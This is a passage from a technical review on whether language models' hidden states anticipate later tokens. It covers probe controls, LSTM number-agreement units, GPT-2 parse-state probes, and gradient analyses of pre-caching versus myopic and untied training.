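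Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, made a comparison of this kind with a strong text-based predictor. They took each plausible next token in turn, ran the model on the text with that token added, and averaged the resulting predictions:

p(x₂ | text) = Σ p(x₂ | text, x₁) · p(x₁ | text)

The sum runs over possible values of x₁. If the model gives "New" a probability of 60% and would then give "York" 90%, this adds 54 percentage points to the probability of "York" at k = 2. The method doesn't require knowing the actual next token. To limit computation, Mehra and colleagues summed only over the most probable tokens that together made up 99% of the probability.

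They compared this text-based method with a decoder that reads hidden states, an extra transformer layer trained to predict the second token from the frozen model's next-to-last layer. The task was German-to-English translation, and the targets were the tokens of the reference translation. Across four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the text-based method's top five guesses included the correct second token 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 61% for the extra layer.

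The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Mehra and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the models behind the text-based figures on translation but left the model beneath the extra layer unchanged. This probably explains little of the difference, since the same mismatch applies to the next token, where the gap was only 2 to 3 points, compared with 14 to 19 for the second token. The extra layer could also attend to the hidden states at every earlier position, which a decoder of a single state can't do. So a large part of what is predictable about the second token seems to become available only when the model runs again with a candidate next token in place. Mehra and colleagues attribute the gap to the later layers, which specialise in the next token and have probably discarded information about the one after it.

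Li and colleagues similarly found that a decoder could answer factual questions as well from the text as from hidden states. Both results show that, without a text-only comparison, a high score is weak evidence that the hidden state contributes anything a reader of the text wouldn't have. Neither result shows that hidden states lack information about later tokens.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

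A probe can also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. In their main example, a probe predicts parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

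A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the larger probe can memorise almost anything. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task barely changed, at 97.2%, while control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

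A direct version of this control for future tokens would assign each current word a random "future token" and train the same probe to predict it. This would show how much the probe can achieve by memorising what follows each word, but it wouldn't detect a probe that infers later tokens from the next one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* suggests how to design a control for that.

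In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

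The equivalent for lookahead would be to shuffle the tokens at k = 2 among positions that share the same next token. In the "New York" and "Los Angeles" case, "York" follows every "New", so the shuffle changes nothing and the control probe still scores 100%. In the cat-and-dog case, the shuffle breaks the link between state and animal, and the control probe drops to 50%. The shuffle tests for the same thing as the conditional measure without changing the probe's inputs.

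A learned map can also make predictions that the network hasn't made. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that a linear map fitted to the input embeddings, before any layer has run, can often reproduce bigram predictions. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, the surprisal of the map's predictions correlated with that of true bigram predictions at above 0.90. The experiment tested only next-token prediction, but a linear map from a hidden state that encodes "New" could presumably produce "York" in a similar way. Fitting the same kind of map to the input embeddings is a simple way to check how much the intervening layers contribute.

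Control tasks are harder to interpret for decoders that reuse a whole language model, such as the learned prompt in *Future Lens*. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes another prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when the labels are random. The hidden state encodes which word it belongs to, and the probe needs that information to look up the tag.

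Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in their synthetic experiments by choosing a target that a linear probe couldn't compute from the input. The input was a random number x and the target was sin(10x), which had a linear correlation with x below 10⁻²⁰. If a linear probe can read sin(10x) from a hidden state, the network must have computed it. Natural text has no target so clearly separate from the input.

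### Which *Future Lens* comparisons are fair?

The learned prompt, which had access to the intervening token, scored 48.4% at k = 2, against 20.1% for the bigram baseline. A bigram table normally uses that token too, but Pal and colleagues don't say which token theirs started from. If it started from the intervening token, the comparison is reasonably fair, and the 28-point margin is good evidence that the transplanted vector adds information beyond that token. That information might be only the topic or the last few words, which a longer n-gram or a text-only network could also use.

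The linear maps have to infer "New" from the vector, but this barely reduces their accuracy in the late layers, where the better of the two recovers the next token almost every time. Their margin of seven to nine points over the bigram baseline therefore suggests that the vector contains information beyond the next token. But the toy cases showed that a difference between two separate scores can be too large or too small as a measure of that information. Training the maps with both the vector and the embedding of "New" as inputs, and again with the embedding alone, would show whether the vector adds anything.

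The results at k = 3 and k = 4 have no baseline. The learned prompt also receives the earlier tokens of the continuation, so the right comparison would be a table of three- or four-token sequences. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines, such as recurrent networks, are possible.

The choice of test positions probably raises all of these scores. The test kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. GPT-J tends to be more confident at such positions, and the learned prompt did much better where it was confident. If this filter replaced a tenth of the test positions, all from the least confident group (26% accuracy at k = 2), with positions from the most confident group (95%), the overall score would rise by about 7 points. How much the filter changed the mix is unknown. All the decoders were tested on the same positions, so the filter casts more doubt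 on the claim that a hidden state reveals the second token "48% of the time" than on the ranking of the decoders.

A later study, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, applied an even stricter filter. It kept only cases where the model correctly predicted both the article, "a" or "an", and the word after it. Linear maps from late layers then had the following word among their top five guesses about 90% of the time. They did much worse at randomly chosen positions that had passed the same filter, so easy examples alone can't explain the result. But the control only compares kinds of position. It doesn't compare the hidden state with the text, so the context may have made the coming noun obvious to any reader. The model also needs to know something about the noun to choose the article, so in this case information about x₂ helps to predict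 x₁.

### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's linear probes lost accuracy steadily with distance, and at k = 8 their top-5 accuracy was no better than a unigram baseline at any layer of the three models. Ma and Rui ran this test as a negative control for their experiments on rhyme, using 1,000 Pile sequences for training and 200 for validation.

The result shows that linear probes don't do well eight tokens ahead by default, so if one does in some special kind of text, the method alone doesn't explain its accuracy. The control establishes less at shorter distances. Ma and Rui compared the probes only with token frequencies, so the accuracy above that baseline could come from common word pairs, the topic or the next token.

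The probes may also have missed a weak signal at k = 8. The validation set contained about 21,000 tokens, or 105 per sequence. If the training sequences were equally long, each probe learned from roughly 105,000 examples. For Qwen3-32B, a linear map from 5,120 numbers to 151,936 vocabulary entries has about 778 million weights, more than 7,000 for every example. For Gemma-3-27B, the ratio is about 13,000.

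The size of the vocabulary is a more specific problem. The probe has a separate row of weights for each vocabulary entry, and it can learn when to raise a token's score only from examples in which that token is the target. With 105,000 examples and 151,936 entries, at least 46,000 tokens were never targets, and the true number must be far higher because common tokens take up most of the examples. The probe can't learn to predict those tokens, whatever the hidden state contains. Yet a hidden state would add the most to plain frequencies for rare names and technical terms. A map that reuses the model's output head, like the second decoder in *Future Lens*, would avoid this problem.

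A probe trained on too little data can miss information that the hidden states contain. When Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, part-of-speech accuracy stayed high, but accuracy at predicting which word each word depends on fell considerably. The vectors were the same throughout, so the loss came from the probe. Similarly, Ma and Rui's confidence intervals, about half a percentage point either way, describe the accuracy of these particular probes, not the information in the hidden states. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat 21,000 tokens from 200 passages as independent.

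However, Pal and colleagues also trained on about 100,000 positions, and their linear maps beat the bigram baseline at k = 2. A strong signal at k = 8, spread over common words, should have shown up too. Ma and Rui's result is therefore good evidence against a large, linearly readable forecast eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but it doesn't rule out a small one or one confined to rare words. Training the probes on ten or a hundred times as much text would show whether the k = 8 curve rises above the baseline.

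## Did recurrent and early language models anticipate sentence structure?

Individual words are hard to predict several positions ahead, but grammar often determines some of their properties. After "The keys to the", many different verbs could come later, but a present-tense verb whose subject is "keys" must be plural, so "are" is possible and "is" is not. Researchers studied this kind of expectation long before anyone looked for future tokens in GPT-J, mostly in recurrent networks, the standard neural language models before transformers.

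Recurrent networks are a cleaner test case than transformers in one respect. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and passes on a state of fixed size, so any information from "keys" that it uses to choose the verb has to be in that state at every step in between. A transformer can attend back to "keys" when it is about to write the verb.

### One state carried forward

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described a simple recurrent network. After each input, the network copies its hidden units' values into a set of context units. At the next step, the hidden units receive both the new input and this copy, and the network makes its next prediction from them. The hidden units' values therefore have to support the current prediction and also serve as memory for later ones.

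Elman trained a network with 20 hidden units to predict the next letter in a stream where b, d and g came in random order, each followed by its own vowels ("ba", "dii" or "guuu"). The network predicted vowels well and consonants badly. But six features encoded each letter, and the error on the feature that marks consonants stayed low throughout. The network could therefore predict when the next consonant would come, though not which one. The input is the same at each "u" of "guuu", so the hidden state must have encoded how many had come so far.

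That count could be a memory of the vowels already read or an expectation of the ones to come. In this stream the two carry the same information, because after two "u"s there is always one left. The same ambiguity often arises in the work on grammar.

Most later studies used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM adds a memory cell with gates:

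Cₜ = fₜ ∘ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(Cₜ)

Cₜ is the content of the cell after word t, C̃ₜ is the candidate for new content, and hₜ is the hidden state that produces the prediction. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies unit by unit. The cell keeps its content unchanged if the forget gate f is 1 and the input gate i is 0, and replaces it with the candidate if f is 0 and i is 1. The output gate o controls how much of the cell reaches hₜ. An LSTM can therefore hold information over many words and use it in a prediction only when it is needed.

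### What "The keys to the cabinet are" requires

Suppose an LSTM uses one cell for the number of the subject. To get the verb right, it would have to do roughly the following:

| Word just read | What the state has to hold | What the number cell does |
|---|---|---|
| The | A noun phrase has begun | Nothing yet |
| keys | Plural subject, main verb still to come | Clears old content and stores "plural" |
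| to | The same, and a phrase describing "keys" has begun | Keeps its content (f = 1, i = 0) |
| the | The same, and a noun is due | Keeps its content |
| cabinet | Plural subject, separate from the singular noun just read | Keeps its content and opens the output gate, which favours "are" over "is" |
| are | The subject's number is no longer needed | Can take new content |

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is four tokens after "keys" (k = 4). At "to", knowing that "keys" is plural hardly helps the network predict the next word, "the". But if the state loses that information there, the network can't reliably choose "are" three positions later. "Cabinet" makes the task harder because it is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb with the opposite number. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "is".

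If a probe decodes "plural" from the hidden state at "the", after the plural noun "keys", the state may be storing the noun's number or predicting the verb's. The noun and verb always match in a grammatical sentence, so a probe trained on one label is also trained on the other. The choice between "a" and "an" is different because it depends on the word that follows. To separate memory from anticipation, researchers need cases where the earlier noun and the coming verb differ in number, or where the sentence requires a feature that no earlier word has.

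### Can a network learn agreement from predicting the next word?

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units on an artificial language of about two dozen words. He compared its hidden states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along one direction, the states for the two sentences stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb. So the network kept track of the subject's number until it reached the main verb, and not afterward.

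The network seems to store information that later predictions require, but it also stored information that they didn't. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", its states distinguished the first relative clause from the second, although no later word depended on the difference. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had found that the states of such a network encode prediction-relevant information about the whole path through a small grammar. Elman adds that in later work by the same group, the states also recorded details of the path that the task never used. So finding information in a recurrent state doesn't prove that a later prediction requires it.

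The representation in Elman's network degraded after about three levels of embedding, and in pilot runs the network failed to learn the language unless training began with simple sentences.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, studied the question in real text, using about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM with 50 hidden units, trained directly to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. The same kind of network trained as a language model gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one in 6.78% of cases. Most sentences are easy, so 6.78% is not a strong result. A network that received only the common nouns, and was trained directly on verb number, had an error rate of 4.2%.

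The difference was clearer in sentences with attractors. The language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and even a Google model with about a billion parameters got 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and his co-authors concluded that predicting the next word was not enough to teach a network this kind of grammar.

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, largely overturned that conclusion. They trained larger, carefully tuned LSTMs on Wikipedia text in four languages and tested agreement across at least three intervening words. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might get the verb right only because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They therefore also replaced the content words at random to make grammatical nonsense, in the spirit of "The colorless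 green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". These are the accuracies on original and nonsense sentences:

| Language | Five-word counts | LSTM limited to five words | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 63.9% / 52.8% | 81.8% / 78.0% | 92.1% / 85.5% |
| English | 63.4% / 43.4% | 70.2% / 58.2% | 81.0% / 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 72.1% / 61.7% | 90.9% / 77.5% | 94.7% / 80.8% |
| Russian | 73.5% / 56.8% | 91.5% / 85.7% | 96.1% / 88.8% |

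Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4% on the same test, only slightly better than the LSTM. Comparing the full LSTM with one limited to five words gives an idea of how much the state carries from further back. The gap between them on nonsense sentences was 16 points in English but only about 3 in Hebrew and Russian. The English result is less certain than the others because it comes from 41 original sentences and their variants.

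On Linzen and colleagues' test sentences, the new language model performed almost as well as their directly trained network. However, the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that LSTMs did poorly on rare patterns such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

### Reading the number and correcting it

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained linear-style probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural from the state of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM at each word. Averaged over positions, the probes for the second layer's memory cells were 91% accurate in sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb form and 65% accurate where it preferred the wrong one.

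They then trained a separate probe for each position and tested it on all the others. Between subject and verb, a probe trained at one word worked about as well at the next, but the probe trained at the subject worked poorly at other positions. The network therefore seems to convert the subject's number into a more stable form soon after reading the noun. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, well before the attractor.

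Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the LSTM just after the subject and used the probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden states and memory cells. They adjusted these vectors slightly to bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, then ran the LSTM on the rest of the sentence. Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones.

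The first increase is only three sentences, from 32 to 35 correct out of 41. The second is better evidence, at about 18 more correct out of 369. The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve a language model, but it shows that the state at the subject influences the choice of a verb several words later.

### Two number units and a syntax unit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) traced the mechanism in the same LSTM to single units. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested agreement on constructed sentences. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the harder sentences with an attractor.

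Unit 776 mattered for plural subjects. Removing it lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% in sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", which have the same pattern as "The keys to the cabinet are". Unit 988 played the same role for singular subjects, and removing it lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the attractor was plural. Both units followed the schedule in the table above, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

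Ten other units also encoded grammatical number, but only that of the most recent noun. They help when the subject and verb are close together, and they may explain some of the LSTM's errors. Units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb.

The gates of the number units need a signal for when to hold and when to update. Lakretz and colleagues found a likely source in unit 1150, whose activity rises from the subject to the main verb, even if other verbs come in between, and drops right after the main verb. Of all the units, it has the strongest connections to the gates of number units 776 and 988. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so that the two units keep their stored values.

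The evidence for this controlling role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. It comes from the connection weights and from an experiment in which removing unit 1150 together with other units that track syntax made agreement worse in most of the sentence types with an attractor.

### Memory of a noun or expectation of a verb?

The clearest separation between memory and expectation comes from a directly trained network in which different units held each. Linzen and colleagues, who trained it, compared openings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb agrees with "toys" in the first and "boy" in the second. One unit followed the number of the coming verb. It held the number of "toys" through "of the boy", but reset at "that" and took its number from "boy". Two other units held memories. In longer examples, one kept the number of the main subject throughout,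 and the other followed the most recent noun.

However, the model was trained to output the coming verb's number, so it is not very surprising that a unit tracked it. The expectation was also fragile. In "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the next verb should agree with "man", but the unit gradually drifted back towards the plural of "houses".

The results from language models are more ambiguous. Unit 776 takes its value from the subject, but its outgoing weights favour plural verb forms, so it could be called a memory or an expectation. The activity of unit 1150 could mean that a verb is still due or that a subject has appeared without its verb, which is the same thing. Giulianelli and colleagues' error cases look more promising because the LSTM preferred a verb that didn't match the subject. After the attractor, their probes' accuracy was below chance, so they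 usually predicted the number of the verb that the LSTM went on to prefer. But the attractor had the same number, so the state may only have recorded the latest noun.

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used a test that doesn't depend on grammatical number. A sentence that opens with "As the doctor studied the textbook" still needs a main clause, such as "the nurse walked into the office". They wrote 23 sentences of this kind, each in four versions, with or without "As" and with or without the main clause. They measured the surprisal of each ending in four models.

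The main clause was less surprising to all four models when the sentence began with "As". This is only modest evidence of expectation, because without "As" the sentence joins two main clauses with a comma, which is unusual anyway. A better test is to end the sentence after "textbook" and check whether the full stop is more surprising with "As" than without it. It was for Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM and a model trained on parsed sentences, but not for a much larger LSTM trained on about 800 million words, or for a small one. In Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, the expectation was weaker when the phrases between "As" and the main clause were longer and more complex.

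Even here, the state might only record that the sentence began with "As" until the model has to predict a full stop or comma. Sentences that mislead the reader give somewhat stronger evidence. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", "brought" at first looks like the main verb, so "tripped" seems out of place. Futrell and colleagues compared this with versions that include "who was" before "brought". Leaving out those words made "tripped" 3.6 bits more surprising, or about 12 times less probable, in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. The increase was 1.9 bits in the largest LSTM and 0.3 in the smallest.

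A record of the words alone would not favour either reading, so the networks must have used the words to form an expectation, which was wrong in this case. But surprisal at "tripped" reflects only the prediction of the next token (k = 1), so it can't show whether the LSTM began to favour the wrong reading at "brought" or only just before "tripped".

### From recurrent networks to GPT-2

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, looked for unfinished analyses of sentence structure in the hidden states of GPT-2, an early transformer. Their main example begins "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be either the object of "left" or the subject of the main clause, as in "the party went on".

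They described an unfinished sentence as a stack of partial trees, each headed by one word. A parser can link the top two trees in either direction or move on to the next word. One of their probes estimates the probability of each action a from the hidden states of the two head words:

P(a) ∝ exp(eₐᵀ MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ)

Here the MLP is part of the probe, and eₐ and bₐ are learned weights for each action. Eisape and colleagues trained the probe on sentences with known parses and then used it to edit GPT-2's hidden states:

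ĥ = h + ε ∇ₕP(a | h)

Eisape and colleagues edited the model's hidden state in small steps towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence, before the word that would resolve the ambiguity. When they edited towards the reading in which "the party" starts a new clause, continuations such as "went on" became about eight times more likely on average at the most responsive layer of the smallest GPT-2. Edits towards the other reading favoured continuations that fit it. Edits using two other probe designs did not produce the expected changes, even though one of those probes predicted the parser's actions better. Eisape and colleagues caution that the effects, though significant at many layers, were small in absolute terms.

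The experiment extends the earlier interventions from a single feature, grammatical number, to a choice between two sentence structures. But unlike an LSTM, GPT-2 doesn't have to carry the structure forward in one state, and the probe reads two hidden states. Later work found that transformers can learn simple syntax without pre-caching, so decoding a parse state doesn't by itself show that the model prepared it for later words. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the same probe design to Pythia-70m, a small transformer.

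## Why would training on the next token alone store anything about later ones?

Training on the next token can also favour vectors that help with later predictions. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the very next token, but training adds up the losses at all positions in a text, and attention lets a vector computed at one position affect the predictions at later ones. If a text contains "in New", an error in predicting the token after "New" can therefore change what the model learns to store at "in".

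### How a later loss changes an earlier vector

The gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Each training step uses it to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the training text is "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", and the model gives "York" too little probability. It makes that prediction at "New", where its layers also attend to the vectors at "in". If slightly changing those vectors would have made "York" more probable, the gradient includes a term for the weights that computed them.

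Wu and colleagues write this as a double sum. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but for the calculation we can treat each position as having its own copy. Let ℓⱼ be the average loss at position j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ its gradient with respect to the copy at position i. The gradient for the shared weights is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The inner sum starts at j = i because a position can't affect predictions made before it. For the last three predictions in the example, the terms form a grid:

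| Copy of the weights at | Loss on "New" | Loss on "York" | Loss on "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| "New" | None | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| "York" | None | None | Diagonal |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms (i < j) change the computation at one position to lower the loss at a later one. The off-diagonal terms are far more numerous (2,016 versus 64 in a text of 64 tokens), but Wu and colleagues found that their combined gradient was smaller than that of the diagonal terms throughout the training of Pythia-410M, a mid-sized transformer.

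*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how both kinds of gradient pass through the same hidden state. The model uses that state both for the present prediction and for later positions, so the two uses can compete for space.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Pre-caching, or computing something at one position because it helps later, comes from the off-diagonal terms. On the breadcrumbs account, these terms make little difference, because the features that help predict "New", such as the text being about a place in New York, also help predict "York".

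Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. The model can still attend from "New" to "in" and learn to use what it finds there, but the loss on "York" can't change what "in" stores. Formally, the weights θ̃ are myopic if setting θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where θ stands for the weights at position i, and the entries before it for the weights at earlier positions. So if the earlier positions keep supplying the same vectors, no other choice of weights would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach.

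A large gap shows that a particular architecture needs pre-caching to do well on particular data. If the gap is small, a model could do almost as well without pre-caching, but an ordinarily trained model might still do it, losing some accuracy on the next token for a similar gain on later ones. To test for this, Wu and colleagues train a second model that only has to predict the next token, while the original model supplies all the earlier vectors. If the second model does much better, the original was giving up accuracy on the next token.

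Measuring the gap also requires myopic training to find good myopic weights. Wu and colleagues prove that this training converges under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum). Neural network losses aren't strongly convex, so a measured gap may partly reflect a harder training problem.

### A task that calls for pre-caching

To find out whether ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues constructed a task that is very hard without it. The data are numbers instead of words. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ from a standard normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

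yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is 0, the model only has to copy xₙ. When it is 1, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten inputs. The sine of the current input is never part of the current answer, so computing it at position n can only help with later answers.

A transformer with two layers could approach the task in two ways:

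| Layer | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | Nothing |
| 2 | Attend to the previous ten positions and add up the stored sines | Attend to the previous ten positions, collect the raw inputs and compute all ten sines at once |

With brute force, a single layer has to approximate a function of ten variables, and each sine goes through more than six full cycles as its input moves from −2 to 2. Attention probably makes this harder, because it returns a weighted sum, and the separate inputs can't be recovered from their sum. If the sines are already stored, attention can add them to get the sum the task requires.

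Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on 30 million sequences of 64 positions for each of four values of p. They then fitted linear probes to the ordinary models' hidden states, and the results matched the pre-caching method layer by layer:

- Before the first layer, the hidden state at position n correlated only with xₙ.
- After the first layer, it also encoded sin(10xₙ), but not the sine of any earlier input.
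- After the second layer, it encoded the sines of the previous ten inputs too. All ten lay along a single direction, as one would expect if the model stores only their sum.

The models must have computed these sines themselves, because a linear probe can't. The myopic models did far worse. The losses below are divided by p, to allow for how rarely the sum is due:

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
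|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Always outputting zero gives a loss of 1.26 at p = 1. At smaller values of p, a model would get the same loss if it copied xₙ correctly and output zero whenever it had to output the sum. The myopic models therefore did only slightly better than that, or no better. At p = 0.3, their loss was more than 300 times that of the ordinary model. The correlations in their hidden states suggest that they used a crude version of brute force.

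Even when p = 0.01, the model computes and stores sines that it mostly never uses. A stored sine is useful only if the switch is 1 at one of the next ten positions, and the probability that this never happens is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The model stores them anyway because it has no way to predict which ones it will need. The 30 million sequences contain about 19 million positions where the sum is due, and each contributes off-diagonal terms that favour storing the sine. Storing it also requires no extra arithmetic, since a transformer does the same amount at each position whatever it stores, and copying one number leaves most of the 128 dimensions in each hidden state free. In natural language, the present prediction needs much more of that space, so this result doesn't show how much pre-caching a real language model does.

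Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written in reverse order and padded with zeros, so that 73 becomes 3 7 0 0 0. Predicting another padding zero is nearly trivial, so the model can use those positions to work on the answer. When they padded the numbers to ten digits instead of five, the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. The myopic model's training didn't reward useful work on the zeros, and the longer input probably made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

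### The same weights at every position

A third reason future information can appear in a hidden state is what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for one position also runs at all the others. A feature that helps predict the token after "New" may also appear at "in", even if it doesn't help with the prediction there and no later position reads it from there.

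Rofin and colleagues pick one hidden state and divide the whole training gradient into three parts that add up exactly:

- *Direct learning* reaches the weights through this hidden state from the loss on the next token.
- *Pre-caching* reaches them through this hidden state from the losses at later positions.
- *Circuit sharing* covers every route that doesn't pass through this hidden state.

Myopic training blocks pre-caching but not circuit sharing, so the myopia gap doesn't measure what a model gains from shared circuits. A myopic model can still contain features that are useless at the positions where they appear. To block circuit sharing as well, Rofin and colleagues use "untied" training, with one set of weights for the first part of each sequence and another for the rest.

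They tested these ideas on two small tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, ten random tokens are followed by ten copies of the most frequent one, with ties broken at random. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often came right after "A" in the first half. The first ten tokens are random in both tasks, so no feature of the earlier text helps predict them.

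| Training | Accuracy on Majority | Accuracy on Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Untied | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic and untied | 96% | 76% |

Majority doesn't need pre-caching, because one attention layer can count the raw tokens when the model has to give the answer. Conditioned Majority needs two layers, the first to mark each token that follows an "A" and the second to count the marked tokens. The mark never helps predict the token immediately after the marked one, so training reinforces marking only through the off-diagonal terms.

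Linear probes tested whether hidden states encoded the most frequent token so far in Majority, and whether they encoded "the preceding token is A" in Conditioned Majority. In the first half of the sequence, both features were weakest in models that were myopic and untied. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing made the features easier to read. In Majority, the feature arose mostly from circuit sharing until the tenth token, where the first answer is due, and mostly from direct learning after that. So even when a probe can read a feature that is useful only for later tokens, the model may have learned it for use at other positions.

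The board game Othello provides a richer test. Placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer only on the move lists of randomly generated games, and fitted probes to read the board from its hidden states. They called a square useful if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal next, and useless otherwise, though a useless square can still matter later in the game.

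They then repeated the training run with the same data and random seed. At every step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the hidden states towards their final encoding of the board. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, in arbitrary units:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
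| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

As expected, direct learning helped the model learn the useful squares but had no clear effect on the useless ones. The model learned the useless squares through pre-caching and, to a larger extent, circuit sharing. The probes were also less accurate on the useless squares than on the useful ones at every layer. These results come from one training run and cover 16 central squares at every fourth move.

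The intervals describe pre-caching's small contribution through one hidden state at a time. Myopic training removes preparation at every position and layer at once, including steps that later computations depend on, so its effect isn't directly comparable. When Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model myopically, training was unstable, the model never became as accurate, and the board was much harder to read from its hidden states.

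### Keeping track of the source

The gradient argument explains how training can store information about later tokens, but not which information is worth storing. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) answer this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* for text from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between a few internal states and emits a token at each move. Textbooks also call these states hidden, but "source states" avoids confusion with the network's hidden states.

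An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each source state. This set of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after a token x the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one source state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

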